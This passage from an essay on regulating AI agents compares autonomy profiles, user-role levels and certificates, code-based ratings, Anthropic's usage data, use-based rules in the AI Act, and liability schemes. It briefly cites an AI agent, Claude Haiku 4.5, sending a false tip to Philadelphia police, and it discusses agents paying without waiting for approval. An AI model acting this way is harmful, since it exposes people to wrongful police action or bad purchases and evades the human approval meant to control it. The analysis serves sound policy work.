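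Efficacy is harder to score because the booking agent doesn't fit any of the scale's three types of surroundings. These are simulated, "mediated", where the agent acts through people, and physical, where it handles objects. The booking agent spends real money without going through a person or handling anything. The table lists its surroundings as mediated and its impact as minor. If the purchase counted as direct action in the physical world, the score would be 3.

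Averaging the scores would be a mistake. The flight-booking agent averages 2.75 and the anti-aircraft gun 2.5, so a law based on the average would treat the booking agent as more serious than the weapon. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this by linking each dimension to a different kind of oversight. Greater autonomy calls for closer monitoring, and greater efficacy calls for stronger safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent is doing what people want, and generality helps to show whether rules for one industry will be enough.

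A profile describes an agent in a particular setting. Fixing the booking agent's seed would change none of its four scores, but giving it access to a company's bank account would raise its efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore see a case for reassessing each deployment regularly. They also say the dimensions still need better measures.

### Levels based on the user's role

Other schemes use a single scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, notes that researchers grade autonomy by how well the agent performs, by its role or by its user's role.

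*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out five levels of autonomy based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement, and distinguishes this from the agent's capability. The same model, with the same tools, could book travel at any of the five levels.

| Level | User's role | How the booking agent would work |
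|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches while the user looks for flights |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the search and asks the user about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Picks a flight and asks only before paying or when stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Books the trip while the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit its agent with evidence that it never exceeds a given level of autonomy. The certifier would run private tests and then certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and operating environment. Changing any of these would require a renewal, which could be quicker if the change was small. Companies may find the levels useful even without certificates. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification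 Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the five levels and applies stricter controls to the higher ones.

The proposed testing method has a flaw. The certifier first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If the agent doesn't succeed often enough, the certifier adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it does. The agent's level is set by the least help it needs to reach the required success rate.

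Suppose the required rate is 90%, and the booking agent books correctly 60% of the time alone and 92% when a user checks its choices. The method would place it at level 4. But if the agent never waits for approval in ordinary use, it will operate at level 5 and keep buying wrong tickets. A regulator wants to know how much the agent can do without help, but the test measures how much help it needs to reach the required rate. A certifier could fix this by also checking whether the agent ever pays before someone approves.

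### Reading the code and watching the machine

Running an agent to find out what it does can be costly or harmful, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents. They rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its parts interact, how it involves people, and how well people can observe it.

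Some ratings come almost directly from the code. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user. Eight could run code of any kind.

Three researchers rated every application, and their overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.65 on how the application involves people but only 0.30 on the actions it can take, partly because developers can add tools of their own that are hard to trace. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness for a regulator, since an agent's possible actions largely determine what harm it can do.

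Reading an agent's code also reveals little about what happens in use, and Feng and colleagues point out that it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. The answer may depend on which actions come before the approval.

An outside observer may have neither the code nor the developer's cooperation. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) proposes comparing a machine's actions with a table of what people do in the same situation. The comparison uses edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. If a human driver slows, signals and turns, and the machine slows and turns, the distance is 1. Pittman then converts the distance to an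 autonomy level from 1 to 5.

The proposal includes no experiment, and its scale gives odd results. A small distance from human behaviour means a low level of autonomy, so a driverless car that drove exactly like a person would rank at the bottom, below one that drove strangely. Resemblance to human behaviour might help reveal that a person is controlling a machine remotely, but it is a poor guide to whether the machine could operate alone.

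Developers can observe far more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch and step in rather than approve actions in advance. The same product can therefore operate at different levels of autonomy depending on who uses it, which complicates the idea that autonomy is purely a design decision.

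Anthropic also had Claude score almost a million individual actions by customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. The scores are one model's estimates of each action in isolation, but they suggest that a rule based on autonomy alone would often target low-risk actions and miss riskier ones.

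### Regulating the use

Most duties in the AI Act depend on what people use a system for. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and policing. One listed use is assessing whether a person is creditworthy. That entry exempts detecting financial fraud, although a bank might use similar software for both. The main exception is general-purpose models, whose developers have duties regardless of how customers use the models.

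This approach reverses the result of the output test for two of the example systems. The credit-scoring model, if it counts as AI, is high-risk because of how a refusal can affect someone's life, while booking holidays isn't on the list.

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, make a similar case about weapons. Designers can add autonomous functions, from navigation to choosing targets, to almost any weapon, so they argue that states can't meaningfully regulate autonomous weapons as a class. Hardly anyone worries about software that plans a robot's path, but many people worry about using facial recognition to pick out people to attack. A law about autonomous weapons would also miss software that only advises commanders, even though that software may lead to many civilian deaths.

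They propose an international database that lists each capability with its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. The entry for facial recognition would cover both identifying friendly soldiers and finding targets. Developers would keep a more detailed record for each weapon, including who is responsible at every stage from design to deployment.

The argument against a single class is convincing about risk, but recording systems in a database doesn't prohibit them. Conn and colleagues also expect the detailed records to stay largely confidential, so other countries couldn't check them. States can combine the two approaches by keeping the class and leaving finer distinctions to the conditions on use, as the UN experts did.

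### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

A legal system can also wait for harm and then decide who pays. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the think tank interface, bases its proposal on British law for self-driving cars. When such a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat isn't responsible for how it drives. An insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

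Soder and colleagues sort AI agents into five levels according to the breadth of their tasks, who controls them and what they can access. They propose that liability should follow control, so the user would bear most of it at the lower levels, and it would shift at the higher levels towards the developers, who are better placed to prevent harm. Their brief also describes AI systems as non-deterministic and therefore unpredictable. That inference doesn't follow, but the proposal doesn't rely on it.

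The boundary is hard to place at Level 3. The brief's summary begins to shift liability towards developers at that level, while its main text leaves users liable up to and including it. In the student fare example, if the booking agent ticks the student box and pays without asking, the developer has more control than the customer. If the customer instead approves a screen that shows only the price, the customer is formally in charge but could not have noticed the problem. A court would have to look at what the screen showed, whatever the agent's level.

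Moving liability to developers could also make users careless, since someone who expects the developer to pay has less reason to choose an agent well. Soder and colleagues reply that neither side should escape liability entirely, and that users would remain responsible for deciding to deploy an agent and for overseeing it where they can. Users of AI agents also have more to check than users of self-driving cars in Britain, because authorities there must approve the cars before they go on the road, and agents have no comparable approval system.

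Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI, from its Infocomm Media Development Authority, offers voluntary guidance on preventing problems. It advises organisations to choose suitable uses, limit each agent's tools and access to data, decide where a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who use it. Its advice is therefore based on use, permissions and human involvement together rather than on any single property.

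### Enforcing more than one line

Profiles are harder to enforce than a single threshold. Four dimensions with six levels each allow 1,296 combinations, and no legislature could write separate duties for each. Raters may also disagree, as they did about what the AutoGen applications could do, and a company facing a fine would challenge every doubtful score.

Defenders of graded profiles can answer that a law needs only a few thresholds, each on the dimension that matters for a particular duty. A rule might require a record of every payment an agent makes, however general the agent is. Using only a few thresholds removes most of the combinations, but somebody still has to judge the cases near each one. A single threshold is easier to apply, but its clear answers are useful only if it measures something relevant, and the output test does not.

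Levels also give developers a reason to keep an agent just below the next level. A developer could move its agent from level 5 to level 4 by adding an "approve" button before payment, even if most users press it without reading. Feng and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that an agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to one that needs only a simple approval to do so.

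This incentive is sometimes useful. Soder and colleagues expect that stricter liability at level 5 would encourage developers to build in real control points, such as approval for financial transactions. If users can refuse a bad purchase and know enough to do so, the developer has reduced the danger by moving down a level. The certifier would have to test whether approvals work, for example by planting bad bookings. Because a certificate sets a maximum level, a product that lets users switch approvals off should get the level that applies when they are off.

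### Agents with no fixed use

Lists of uses work best for software that does one job. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then rank job applicants, and only ranking applicants is on the AI Act's list. Soder and colleagues give this as a reason to classify agents by autonomy instead.

The Act partly addresses this. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the duties of a provider, even if the original developer never intended that use. The European Commission can also add new uses to the list. These rules work if someone decides to use the agent for recruitment, but less well if the agent ends up performing a listed use while following a vague instruction such as "sort out my inbox", since the inbox might contain job applications.

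An agent can also do harm when nobody has deployed it for a risky use. Nobody had deployed Claude Haiku 4.5 for police work when it sent the false tip in Philadelphia, so a list of risky uses would probably not have covered it. A rule about the action, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent submits a statement to a public authority, would have applied whatever the agent's task.
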